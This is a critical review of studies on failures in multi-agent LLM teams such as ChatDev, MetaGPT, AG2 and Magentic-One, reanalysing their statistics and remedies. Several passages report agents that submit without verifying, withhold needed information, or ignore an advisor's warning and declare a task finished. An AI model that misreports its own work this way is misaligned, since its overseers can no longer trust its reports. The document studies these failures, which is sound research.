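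Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. Their data support the claim about harm better than the claim about improvement. A program could verify only the list of specifications in each report, and 85 of the 86 reports had every specification right. The manager had almost nothing to correct there, so the experiment couldn't show that verification makes authority useful.

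They recommend that revisions be triggered by a failed check, such as a missing section or an unsupported claim, rather than by the manager's judgement. This fits the MetaGPT results, but they haven't yet compared the two triggers. Software can easily detect a missing section, but unsupported claims are harder. The critic's tool scores a claim by how closely it resembles passages in the source material and labels it verified if the score is above a fixed threshold, so a claim that a laptop's battery lasts eight hours might well pass because of a review that puts it at three.

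## Adding clearer roles and checks to existing teams

A developer whose agent team keeps failing will probably try simple fixes before building a new team, usually rewriting the prompts to define each agent's job and adding a check before the run ends. Cemri and colleagues tried both on AG2 and ChatDev, using models from 2023 and 2024.

### A maths team in AG2

AG2 is a framework for building agent teams. In MathChat, the team in this case study, a student agent works on a maths problem with an assistant agent that can write and run Python code. Under its original prompt, the assistant can solve the problem with a program, by reasoning alone, or step by step with calculations along the way. The only checking instruction in the prompt is to correct invalid results when working step by step.

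Cemri and colleagues first rewrote this prompt. The new version puts the same three ways of working under clear headings and adds a verification routine. The assistant has to take a deep breath (a common prompting trick), recheck its solution in a section marked VERIFICATION, and answer only when it is confident. It also has to answer "None" if a problem leaves out a necessary figure.

In one AG2 trace, the assistant made the kind of mistake that this routine might catch. The problem gives eight of Sally's quiz scores and a mean of 70 that includes one more score, which she has forgotten. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and concluded that the forgotten score was 130, when it was 60.

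Their other change replaced the pair with three agents. A Problem Solver solves the problem without tools, a Coder writes and runs Python, and a Verifier compares the two solutions. Only the Verifier can end the conversation, and its prompt instructs it not to do so until it has both solutions. The prompt also instructs it to reject any solution that relies on an assumed value. That rule would apply to the case where an AG2 agent made up a price of $20 for some fish.

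Cemri and colleagues print a conversation in which this team works out how many lawns Sara must mow to afford a jacket and shoes. The Problem Solver gets 17, the Coder's program prints 17, and the Verifier accepts. The prompts ask for independent solutions, but the Coder has already seen the Problem Solver's answer and says its own program's output "should be 17". The program also rounds down. This does no harm here because Sara needs $170 and earns $10 a lawn, but if she needed $175, the program would still print 17 instead of 18.

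The researchers tested each version six times on the same 200 problems, chosen at random from GSM-Plus. The table gives the percentage solved and what is presumably the standard deviation across the six runs.

| Version of MathChat | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 |
| New prompt | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 |
| Three agents | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |

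With GPT-4, the new prompt led to ten more correct solutions on the 200 problems than the original, and the three-agent team led to one or two more. Cemri and colleagues report that the new prompt's gain was significant in a Wilcoxon test on paired results, but the three-agent team's was not (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, each change led to nine or ten more correct solutions (p = 0.03 for each).

With six pairs of runs, the smallest two-sided p-value that the usual paired version of this test can give is 2/64, or 0.031. The reported 0.03 therefore probably means that each changed team beat the original in all six pairs, which makes run-to-run luck an unlikely explanation. But all six runs use the same problems, so the test can't show that the gain would hold on a different 200 problems.

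It is also unclear whether checking produced the gain. Some of the problems can't be solved as written. In one AG2 trace, the assistant correctly said that a question about ribbon lacked the necessary measurements, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. The rule about answering "None" lets the team end this loop, and it could account for several of the ten extra problems without any verification. It can't be the whole explanation, since the Verifier had the same rule and the three-agent team still gained almost nothing with GPT-4. Cemri and colleagues didn't test the rule separately.

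### New prompts and a review loop for ChatDev

In ChatDev's traces, the chief product officer sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive, or ended their discussion before they had dealt with all the customer's constraints. Cemri and colleagues compare this behaviour to research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents and tend to have strict hierarchies.

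Cemri and colleagues wrote new prompts that specify who is in charge. The chief executive may make final decisions and end conversations, and the other agents are told whom they report to. The test engineer is also told to check edge cases and not to settle for "generic and superficial cases". Cemri and colleagues say they ensured that only senior agents could end a conversation. But the new prompts they print give the chief executive this power without taking it away from anyone else, and the product officer's prompt isn't among them. Unless they also changed the software, a product officer could probably still end a discussion too early.

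The other change was to the topology. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, in order, but the new version can send work back for revision. The run ends only when the chief technology officer (CTO) agent confirms that the team has dealt with all review comments, or when the run reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The paper's appendix describes it that way, while the main text of the current version attributes the same 15.6-point gain to a check of the program against the task's high-level goals. Both descriptions may be accurate if the CTO agent compared the program with the customer's request before approving it. But a program can pass every review without meeting the customer's goals, especially if the reviewers check only surface features, as many in the MAST traces did. The printed CTO prompt contains no instructions for approving a program, so a developer who wants to copy the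 result can't tell whether to add a loop, a goal check or both.

Cemri and colleagues tested both changes on 32 programming tasks, including a chess game and a body mass index calculator, and on the short Python problems in HumanEval.

| Version of ChatDev | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% | 91.5% |

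The percentages for the programming tasks correspond to 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks, so the largest gain in either case study is five programs. On HumanEval, the new prompts added about one solved problem and the loop added about three.

An exact paired test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce differences at least this large. It counts only the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and treats each as a fair coin toss. If the review loop solved five new tasks and lost none, the p-value is the chance of five tosses all landing the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If it solved six new tasks and lost one, the p-value is 0.125. Cemri and colleagues don't report which tasks changed, so the last column of the next table shows the most favourable case, in which no tasks were lost.

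| Change | Solved before and after | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | p if no task got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, programming tasks | 8 → 11 of 32 | 9.4 | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Review loop, programming tasks | 8 → 13 of 32 | 15.6 | 62.5% | 0.0625 |
| New prompts, HumanEval | 147 → 148 of 164 | 0.7 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Review loop, HumanEval | 147 → 150 of 164 | 1.9 | 2.0% | 0.25 |

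The increase from 25.0% to 40.6% is a gain of 15.6 percentage points. It is also a relative gain of 62.5%, or five programs on top of the eight that ChatDev could already write. The relative gain looks much more impressive because ChatDev started so low.

The figures also appear to come from a single run of each version, whereas AG2's come from six. ChatDev's score can change a lot without any intervention. The original ChatDev solved 25.0% of the tasks here but 33.3% on ProgramDev, a slightly different set of 30 tasks. That difference is almost as large as the gain from the new prompts.

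### Are the gains large enough to matter?

The case studies can be read optimistically or pessimistically. On the optimistic reading, a few paragraphs of text and a review loop improved both teams without a better model. The new AG2 prompt cut the failure rate with GPT-4 from 15.25% to 10.25%, or by about a third. With the review loop, ChatDev wrote five programs that it couldn't write before. A model judge found fewer MAST failures after each of these changes.

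The results can be read pessimistically, because 19 of the 32 programs still didn't work even though most of the tasks were standard exercises. Cemri and colleagues took this view in the March 2025 version of their paper, writing that even the improved performance was too low for real use and that many "obvious" fixes have severe limitations. They recommended deeper changes, such as thorough verification, standard message formats and agents that act only when they are confident enough.

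The March version and the current one have the same results table but differ in emphasis. The March version gave the case studies their own section in the main text, and its introduction reported a 14% improvement for ChatDev, which matches neither the percentage-point gains nor the relative gains. The current version cites gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points in the main text and moves the case studies to an appendix, which still says that the changes don't amount to substantial improvements.

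The evidence of improvement is stronger for AG2, where the gain is modest but repeated. For ChatDev, a real gain seems likely, but 32 tasks are too few to say how large it is. The loop also gave the team more attempts at each program, and Cemri and colleagues didn't give the original ChatDev the same amount of computing, for example by running it several times and keeping the best program.

Most programs still failed, but that doesn't show that deeper changes would work. Nobody tested deeper changes in these case studies, and the review loop was already a change to the team's structure. Cemri and colleagues also conjectured that better models alone won't remove the failures on their list. The case studies can't test this because they never give the same ChatDev team a stronger model. The closest thing to a comparison is Manus, a commercial agent that solved 60% of the 30-task ProgramDev set.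 Its model and traces aren't public, so we can't tell whether it did better because of its model or its organisation.

Later papers haven't always described the baseline correctly. *AgentAsk* (2025), which proposes a module that asks for clarification at handoffs, cites Cemri and colleagues for a success rate of about 25% on "difficult programming tasks". The 25% is presumably ChatDev's original score, and the tasks include simple ones such as a body mass index calculator.

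### Planning rounds, reminders and shared notes

Some scaffolds, extra instructions or steps that support the agents, require even fewer resources than new roles. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on teams of 2 to 100 agents without assigned roles. Each agent holds one piece of the data, such as part of a list of numbers, and the agents must exchange messages until they all know the answer. The score is the share of agents that submit the correct answer.

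The tasks come in three kinds. In pooling tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect everyone's partial result. In chain tasks, such as computing a running total, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. In tasks like sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other.

The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and sent each other direct messages. One scaffold added a planning round for the agents to discuss strategy before exchanging any data. Another reminded them in every round which actions were available, and the last suggested keeping a shared workspace for intermediate results.

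| Average score | Pooling | Chain | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 62.9% | 39.9% | 11.5% |
| Planning round | 64.3% | 47.2% | 17.8% |
| Reminder of actions | 65.1% | 41.3% | 12.1% |
| Shared workspace | 63.7% | 44.6% | 14.9% |

All nine changes are improvements, and the planning round helped most on the harder tasks. But each percentage covers ten tasks at six team sizes, with one run of each combination, so a difference of 7.3 points is about four runs out of 60. The nine comparisons also share a baseline, so if the teams without a scaffold scored slightly low by chance, every scaffold would look helpful.

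A planning round may add little because agents usually plan anyway. Among the runs whose behaviour Liu, Yang and colleagues compared, agents discussed strategy in 93.5% of successful runs and 87.2% of failed ones. They did some kind of verification in 98.7% of successful runs and 95.9% of failed ones. An instruction to plan or check can't change much in a team that already does so.

According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, it mattered more whether agents stopped to confirm that they agreed before going on. In one successful run, ten agents searching for the largest number each confirmed their understanding with two neighbours before submitting. The researchers suggest making such checkpoints a formal part of the procedure, but the three scaffolds didn't include one. None of the scaffolds prevented the most common kinds of failure, which were submitting too early, submitting conflicting answers,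 and getting the calculation wrong despite having all the data.

### Editing a failed run and trying again

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repair individual failed runs, whereas a new prompt or topology applies to every run, including those that would have succeeded anyway. They tested these repairs mainly on Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator makes plans and directs other agents, such as one that operates a web browser.

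DoVer splits the trace wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan is a separate attempt with its own possible mistakes. A model reads each attempt, guesses which step went wrong, and rewrites either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction at that step. The software then restores the team to its state just before that step and lets it continue with the new text. Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times, using GPT-4o for both the team and the edits.

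| Tasks | Failed runs | Failed runs with an edit | Edited attempts | Success rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 | 23 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, all three levels | 26 | 25 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 25 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSM-Plus, with an AG2 team | 214 | 141 | 198 | 49.0% |

The last column is the success rate of the edited attempts, although Ma and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of failures that DoVer recovers. With GSM-Plus, the model proposed no edit for 73 of the 214 failed runs, in some cases because it wrongly concluded that nobody had made a mistake. DoVer could therefore have repaired at most the other 141, or 66% of the failures. If it repaired half of those 141, it fixed about a third of all failures.

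The main comparisons also don't include a rerun from the same step with no edit. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some failed attempts would have succeeded on another try. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 49.0% comes from the edits.

Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two simpler methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs of mixed difficulty. In one, a model criticised the final answer and then rewrote it. In the other, the team received the criticism and worked for one more round. Neither method repaired any of the runs. Ma and colleagues argue that by the end of a long run, a team is too far off course for a correction to help.

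The comparison was uneven because DoVer made about four edits per failed run and tried each three times, while the simpler methods apparently got one chance each. Still, 26 chances at a success rate of 17.6% would give four or five successes on average, so the number of chances probably doesn't explain the whole difference. This is some evidence that a check works better when it comes soon after the mistake.

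Clearer instructions can't make up for a missing tool, and DoVer's edits often failed because the agents couldn't carry them out. On one GAIA task, the new instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the foot of an article and look for a link to a paper, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Such cases, which Ma and colleagues class as inconclusive, made up 29% to 67% of the edited attempts on the three Magentic-One sets. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and fixed its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks from this group.

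In other cases, the model misdiagnosed the failure. On a question about a train timetable, it decided that the browsing agent hadn't found a data file and told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, and it still failed after following the instruction.

It can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 GAIA failures in which earlier researchers had labelled the responsible agent and step, and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In one trace, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Clearer instructions for either agent might have prevented the failure. This complicates any attempt to fix a team by assigning responsibilities more clearly, including the new ChatDev prompts.

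DoVer also comes close to repeating the AG2 case study. Its maths team used the prompts that Cemri and colleagues published, with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and failed 214 of 2,400 GSM-Plus problems. Its 91.1% success rate is higher than any in the original study, which used 200 problems. But Ma and colleagues didn't compare the old prompts with the new ones, so their result can't confirm the gain.

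### Failure lists as checklists, and newer models

Developers can also give agents the MAST list of failures. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the MAST modes as a checklist when a model screens a team's trace for faults. Much of the MAST group went on to develop AdaMAST, described in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). In this method, models read a system's traces and write a failure list for that system, including failures tied to its roles and subject. Before anyone uses the list, models also test whether separate readers apply it consistently.

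An agent with such a list reviews its recent work at set points, for example after using a tool, and always before submitting. If it finds a listed failure, it gets up to three attempts to repair it, and then must report any remaining problem instead of claiming success. This verification step uses a specific list of questions, unlike the general instruction to verify in the AG2 prompt.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, with a coding agent called SWE-agent. It solved 30 of the tasks (60%) when it wrote free-form reflections on its mistakes, 34 (68%) with the original MAST list and 35 (70%) with a list tailored to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improved from 64.0% to 70.7% with a tailored list. These gains are about the size of those from the new prompts in the two case studies, but several of the systems in the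 paper are single agents, so their gains aren't evidence about roles or handoffs.

They also used AdaMAST to improve whole systems automatically. A program repeatedly rewrites a team's prompts, topology or tools and keeps the versions that score well. On all five benchmarks they tried, it found better systems when given diagnoses based on the failure list than when given free-form reflections. This automates what Cemri and colleagues did by hand with ChatDev, and the program chooses from many more versions.

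Nobody seems to have repeated the AG2 or ChatDev comparisons with models from 2026. The nearest evidence is about coding agents working for a user. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports tests of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, that used the same final checks and varied only how the agent received the work. On average, the models completed 40.3% of tasks when they got the whole specification at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections as they worked.

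Procedure can still make a large difference to recent models, but these agents needed between one and about four corrective messages per task from outside, which a team reviewing its own work would not receive. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained most from receiving the requirements in stages, and Grok 4.6 gained most from the version with corrections.

The same tests show why a small gain is hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra gained little because it already did well without corrections, while Hy3 gained little because it kept failing even with them. ChatDev's gain of three HumanEval problems may be small for the same reason as Astra's, since the original team had only 17 left to solve. On the 32 programming tasks, the original team had 24 left, and the changed team solved five more.

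A repeat of the ChatDev study with newer models would need more tasks. Cemri and colleagues have since built a 100-task version of ProgramDev and used it to compare models and teams. If adding the review loop fixed 26 failing tasks and broke 10 passing ones, the gain would again be about 16 points, but p would be about 0.01.

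## Whether failures disappear or change place

The clearest case of one kind of failure falling while another rises is the comparison of MetaGPT with ChatDev.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev with GPT-4o on the 100-task version of ProgramDev. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. They suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep agents to their tasks and roles, while ChatDev emphasizes verification, with separate review and testing phases.

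They also ran both systems with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B. The table gives the number of traces, out of 100, in which the judge found each failure mode.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Disobeys its role | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
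| Loses conversation history | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Restarts the conversation | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Drifts off the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Withholds information | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignores another agent's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
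| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

Adding up the modes in each category gives the totals below, which can exceed 100 because one trace can show several modes.

| Category | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
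| Task verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
| All failures | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With Qwen, MetaGPT had more than four times as many verification failures as ChatDev, and they made up 61% of its failures, compared with 10% of ChatDev's. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT had fewer failures than ChatDev in all three categories, so its procedure doesn't always lead to more verification failures. MetaGPT's total was lower than ChatDev's by about the same proportion with both models (27% and 28%).

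Some of the Qwen shift comes from how MAST defines its categories. It counts going on too long as a design issue and stopping too early as a verification failure. ChatDev's runs nearly always went on too long and almost never stopped too early, while MetaGPT's often stopped too early and rarely went on too long. The two kinds of stopping failure together fell from 95 to 50, an improvement that is not visible in the category totals. However, verification failures rose from 28 to 83 even when premature termination is excluded.

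These counts also don't measure whether the programs worked. People checked that for several of the smaller sets of traces, but the 100-task sets have only the judge's labels. MetaGPT's extra verification failures may have left it with far fewer working programs or only slightly fewer.

### Displacement, unmasking or the judge

If the Qwen shift is displacement, something in MetaGPT's procedure causes the verification failures. If it is unmasking, ChatDev's checks are just as weak, but its runs break down before the weakness can show. A third possibility is that the two systems check their work about equally badly and the judge flags this more often in MetaGPT's traces.

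The evidence fits poorly with unmasking, the idea that reducing repetition exposes verification failures it had hidden. With CodeLlama, ChatDev's runs repeated steps and ran on too long about as often as they did with Qwen, yet the judge found incomplete verification in 67 of them and incorrect verification in 69. Runs full of repetition can still show verification failures. ChatDev's software ends a stuck conversation after ten rounds and moves on, so repetition wastes time but usually shouldn't keep a run from reaching review. If a run did break down before any check, the judge should have labelled it as having no verification, which would have raised ChatDev's count.

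The size of the gap is also hard to explain by unmasking. If Qwen's checks were missing or incomplete as often in ChatDev as in MetaGPT (51 of 100 runs), ChatDev's 16 cases would mean that only about 31 of its runs reached the checking stage. The same calculation for premature termination gives about two runs.

Displacement is a better explanation, at least for premature termination. A MetaGPT agent acts once the documents it needs have arrived, so the run presumably ends when no agent has anything left to do, even if the program is unfinished. This arrangement would prevent endless conversations but also cause early stops.

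ChatDev may do better at verification because it has two phases for finding faults. If so, MetaGPT's documents aren't harming verification, and a developer could add a testing phase to MetaGPT and probably keep its low rate of design failures.

The CodeLlama results are also evidence against a simple bias in the judge. If missing checks were easier to spot in MetaGPT's documents than in ChatDev's conversations, MetaGPT should have looked worse with both models, but with CodeLlama it looked better. A subtler bias is still possible, because Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms and warn that an automated judge might confuse them. They also checked the judge on only ten traces, too few to show how well it detects any single mode in either system.

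They also tested whether the judge's labels predict success, without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. Incorrect verification appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones, compared with 16.7% and 27.8% for MetaGPT. Incomplete verification was more common in MetaGPT's successful runs (16.7%) than in its failed ones (5.6%). They conclude that the systems' checks are flawed even when the program works.

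These figures seem to contain a mistake. The percentages fit 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT, which agrees with the failure rates that Cemri and colleagues report for the 30-task ProgramDev set. When successful and failed runs are combined, the two systems have identical counts for all 14 failure modes, including 7 runs with incorrect verification, 3 with incomplete verification and 6 with step repetition. Two different systems would almost never match so exactly, so somebody probably attached one set of labels to both. If so, the percentages for at least one system are wrong, and they can't show how the judge treats the two systems.

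*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also reports errors in successful runs, in this case by teams that debate a question over several rounds. A model that was not told the outcomes labeled 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones.

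To separate the three explanations, researchers could give the checking stages of both systems the same programs, some with planted bugs, and count the bugs each stage misses. If MetaGPT missed more, its checks would explain the difference. If both missed the same number, the difference must come from what reaches the checks or from the judge. This test wouldn't need the judge, because the researchers would already know which programs had bugs. To test the judge, people could label a sample of the original traces from both systems, with a matching number of successes and failures.

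Even this experiment wouldn't show which part of the procedure matters, because the two systems differ in more than their procedures. The choice of model also has a large effect. MetaGPT had 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it had many verification failures with both.

### Changing one part of a team

Comparing a team with a modified version of itself avoids most of these problems. Cemri and colleagues had the judge label AG2 and ChatDev before and after changes to their prompts and topology. They report that failures decreased across the different modes, and that in both systems the new topologies reduced them more than the new prompts did. They don't mention any mode that became more common.

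This is better evidence that failures disappeared than the comparison of whole systems. But the ranking of the changes doesn't match the success rates, since AG2's new prompt solved more problems than its three-agent team with GPT-4.

The changes also put explicit signs of checking into the traces, such as AG2's VERIFICATION section and its Verifier agent, so the judge could have found fewer missing checks even if the checks were no better. Human labels on the same runs, with these headings and names removed, would help show whether this happened.

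Pitre and colleagues made similar comparisons on a larger scale, using 7,300 debates among open-weight models in which teams answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Expanding a team from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common, but more debates failed because the group suppressed a correct minority answer or didn't recover after an agent declined to answer. Overall failures didn't fall significantly. This is probably the clearest example of displacement in these studies, because a larger team has more chances to outvote the agent that is right.

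Adding a hierarchy made the teams switch back and forth between answers less often, but they failed about as often overall. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. Debating teams don't pass work through stages the way MetaGPT does, so these results may not carry over to a software team. They do resemble what Yang and colleagues found when they removed roles from a team solving maths problems.

Access to evidence made far more difference. When the agents could retrieve documents, their failure rate on two sets of questions that require combining several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors, such as agreeing too early, accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures, but they became less common overall because far fewer debates failed.

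### Misalignment and message standards

Cemri and colleagues argue that message formats alone won't fix inter-agent misalignment, although it seems the best suited of the three MAST categories to a strict format. Two recent standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent to Agent, define common message formats so that agents and tools from different providers can work together. But the misalignment in the MAST traces occurred between agents that shared a framework and could already exchange messages in ordinary language. On this account, the agents failed because they didn't work out what the others needed to know, which takes what psychologists call theory of mind. The remedy would then be better message content, or models trained to infer what their partners need.

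In one AppWorld trace, the agent that operated the phone app had information about the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the task failed after repeated failed login attempts.

This argument shows that incompatible formats can't be the only cause of misalignment, but required fields might still help. The agents in this example were free to leave things out, and a required field for login details might have prevented the failure, if the form's designer had thought to include one. Cemri and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also list standard communication protocols among the structural remedies for misalignment, arguing that unstructured text is ambiguous.

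The MetaGPT comparison doesn't settle whether failures disappear or change place. MetaGPT's agents pass on documents with fixed headings, and with GPT-4o and CodeLlama they had about half as many misalignment failures as ChatDev's, or fewer. With Qwen the counts were almost the same, and MetaGPT's agents ignored another agent's input more often (12 traces against 2). HyperAgent also has a fixed format, with one field for context and one for the request in each planner message, and it still has some misalignment failures.

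Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined how many of the misalignment traces involve theory of mind in a testable form. They tried to turn each trace into a question about what another agent knew and how the first agent should have responded. A trace qualified if the other agent had identifiable knowledge or intentions, the first agent failed to account for them, the trace showed what a better action would have been, and the question had a reasonably clear answer. Two people classified 17 of 18 trial traces the same way.

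Of 242 traces from four systems, 39 (16%) produced a usable question. In one of the 39, a programmer agent sent a scheduling tool a time in hours and minutes, but the tool's hour field accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester didn't check the format before testing the schedule. Ishfaq and Melo also excluded 258 traces from AG2's maths team because the assistant's partner only runs code and has no beliefs or knowledge to misjudge.

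The criteria are strict, so theory of mind may play a part in more than 16% of the cases. The share depended heavily on the model. In MetaGPT, 28 of 53 misalignment traces from GPT-4o qualified, compared with 8 of 78 from Claude and Qwen and none of 86 from CodeLlama. In many of the traces that didn't qualify, especially those from CodeLlama and ChatDev, agents mostly echoed their prompts, repeated the same exchange or followed conflicting settings. CodeLlama's high misalignment counts may therefore have little to do with how the team organises its communication.

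None of the 13 ChatDev traces examined qualified, often because a setting in the framework was partly to blame. In one, the customer asked for a command-line program, but ChatDev's settings included a graphical design, and the team drifted from the request. The procedure helped cause this failure because its preference for graphical interfaces, which had seemed useful in Qian and colleagues' tests, conflicted with the customer's request.

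Ishfaq and Melo then tried to train a small model on the 39 questions. The training barely changed the model's weights, and it gave the same answers to new questions as the untrained model. It remains unknown whether training agents to track what their partners know would reduce misalignment.

### What a failure checklist leaves behind

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues more recently examined the failures that remain after a procedure improves. SWE-agent solved 25 of the 50 software repair tasks without any reflection and 35 with the tailored checklist.

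Without reflection, the most common failures were repairs with unclean contents (13 tasks) and repairs that the agent had tested only in an improvised way (12 tasks). With the tailored list, unclean repairs disappeared, but improvised testing still occurred in 14 tasks. Like the reviewers in the MAST traces, the agent did best at the check it could do just by reading.

The agent failed nine of the tasks under every version of the instructions, so its failures on those nine can be compared directly. With no reflection, and also with free-form reflection, six of the nine failed mainly at verification, because the agent submitted without checking its recent work. That number fell to one with the original MAST list and to three with the tailored list. With each list, six of the nine failed mainly because the agent implemented the repair wrongly.

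This looks like unmasking, where fixing one failure exposes another. The nine tasks are the same throughout, so the change can't come from easier or harder tasks reaching the later stage. The agent seems to have checked its work more. The remaining problem was a wrong repair, which may have been there all along. Still, nine tasks from a single run are very few.

The two sets of labels are also hard to reconcile. The agent with the tailored list failed 15 tasks. If improvised testing was the main failure in 14 of those, at most one of the nine hardest tasks could have failed mainly for another reason. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues may have labelled solved tasks as well, or counted some improvised testing as an implementation failure, but they don't explain which.

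They made a much larger comparison in their automatic search for better teams. They tested the teams on 655 competition problems and had a model assign each failure a main cause from the same list. The columns show the starting team and the best teams found with three kinds of feedback.

| Main cause of failure | Starting team | Free-form feedback | MAST list | Tailored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
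| Poor reasoning by a solver | 67 | 42 | 32 | 34 |
| Wrong output format | 16 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong final answer from a checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All labelled failures | 107 | 79 | 61 | 55 |

The team found with the tailored list had eight failures in which its checker gave a wrong final answer, a kind of failure none of the other teams had. These look like displaced failures, because a checker can make this mistake only if the procedure lets it give final answers. But the team had about half as many failures as the starting team, so the new ones were a small drawback.

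The comparison is slightly biased toward this picture. The list was built from traces of the search that produced the winning team, so it includes failures of that team's roles. The team found with free-form feedback used critics and improvers, whose mistakes may not have their own entry and so may be counted under another cause. Each column also comes from a single search.

During the search, 12 of the 28 listed failure types had stopped appearing by the 92nd version of the team, but the number of failures found per version stayed about the same. The remaining failures were less severe on average, and a weighted total fell by 23%. As the search added roles, failures tied to particular roles grew from 39.8% to 46.9% of the total, as would be expected if each new role brings a few new ways to fail.

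### Advice that an agent ignores

A team can also improve its checking by consulting a stronger model. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model (Gemini 3 Flash) does the work in Magentic-One and a stronger one (Gemini 3.1 Pro) advises it. The advisor reads the task and the work so far, then recommends next steps. The orchestrator adds this advice to the next instruction, but the cheaper model still decides what to do.

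The team can ask for advice before a step, when it is stuck, or just before it delivers its answer. Sowietzki and colleagues compared several ways of choosing when to ask, each limited to four consultations per task. One was a fixed procedure, with advice at the start, at the end and whenever the work stalled. Another was a rule learned from earlier runs, based on how far the work had progressed, whether the latest output showed an error and whether the team had already received advice. They tested each version three times on 50 software repairs and had a model assign each failed run one main MAST failure.

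| When the team gets advice | Tasks solved | Failed runs (of 150) | Failures mainly from verification | Failures mainly from ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 123 | 86% | no figure |
| When the orchestrator asks | 29.3% | 106 | 83% | 0% |
| At random points | 28.0% | 108 | 68% | 16% |
| At fixed points | 41.3% | 88 | 46% | 47% |
| When the learned rule says so | 48.0% | 78 | 34% | 58% |

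Between the top and bottom rows, verification failures fell from about 106 runs to 26, but failed runs fell only from 123 to 78. Ignored input accounts for much of the difference and was the main failure in about 45 runs with the learned rule.

This shift is partly a change in how failures are labeled. Sowietzki and colleagues reviewed 40 traces by hand. Whenever the advisor's last message had warned that a run was off track, the warning had reached the cheaper model, which corrected nothing and declared the task finished. Without an advisor, the same mistake would probably count as incorrect verification. The advice didn't cause these failures, so they shouldn't be called displaced, but it gave the model enough information to detect that its work was wrong.

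The judge's labels may overstate the shift somewhat. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that gave the advice, so it may have been biased toward treating the advice as worth attention. The human reviewers agreed with the judge's main label on 35 of the 40 traces, but on only 7 of the 10 from the learned rule. Sowietzki and colleagues caution against reading the labels as the cause of each failure.

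In a set of customer-service tasks, the cheaper model ignored advice less than 7% of the time, but on software repairs the rate peaked at 36% to 40% just before delivery. Advice also seemed to help most at that point. In the training runs, where the software chose partly at random whether to consult, a first consultation before delivery raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points when the latest output showed no error. The margin of error is wide (15 to 85 points), but the effect was positive at most of the other delivery points where it could be measured.

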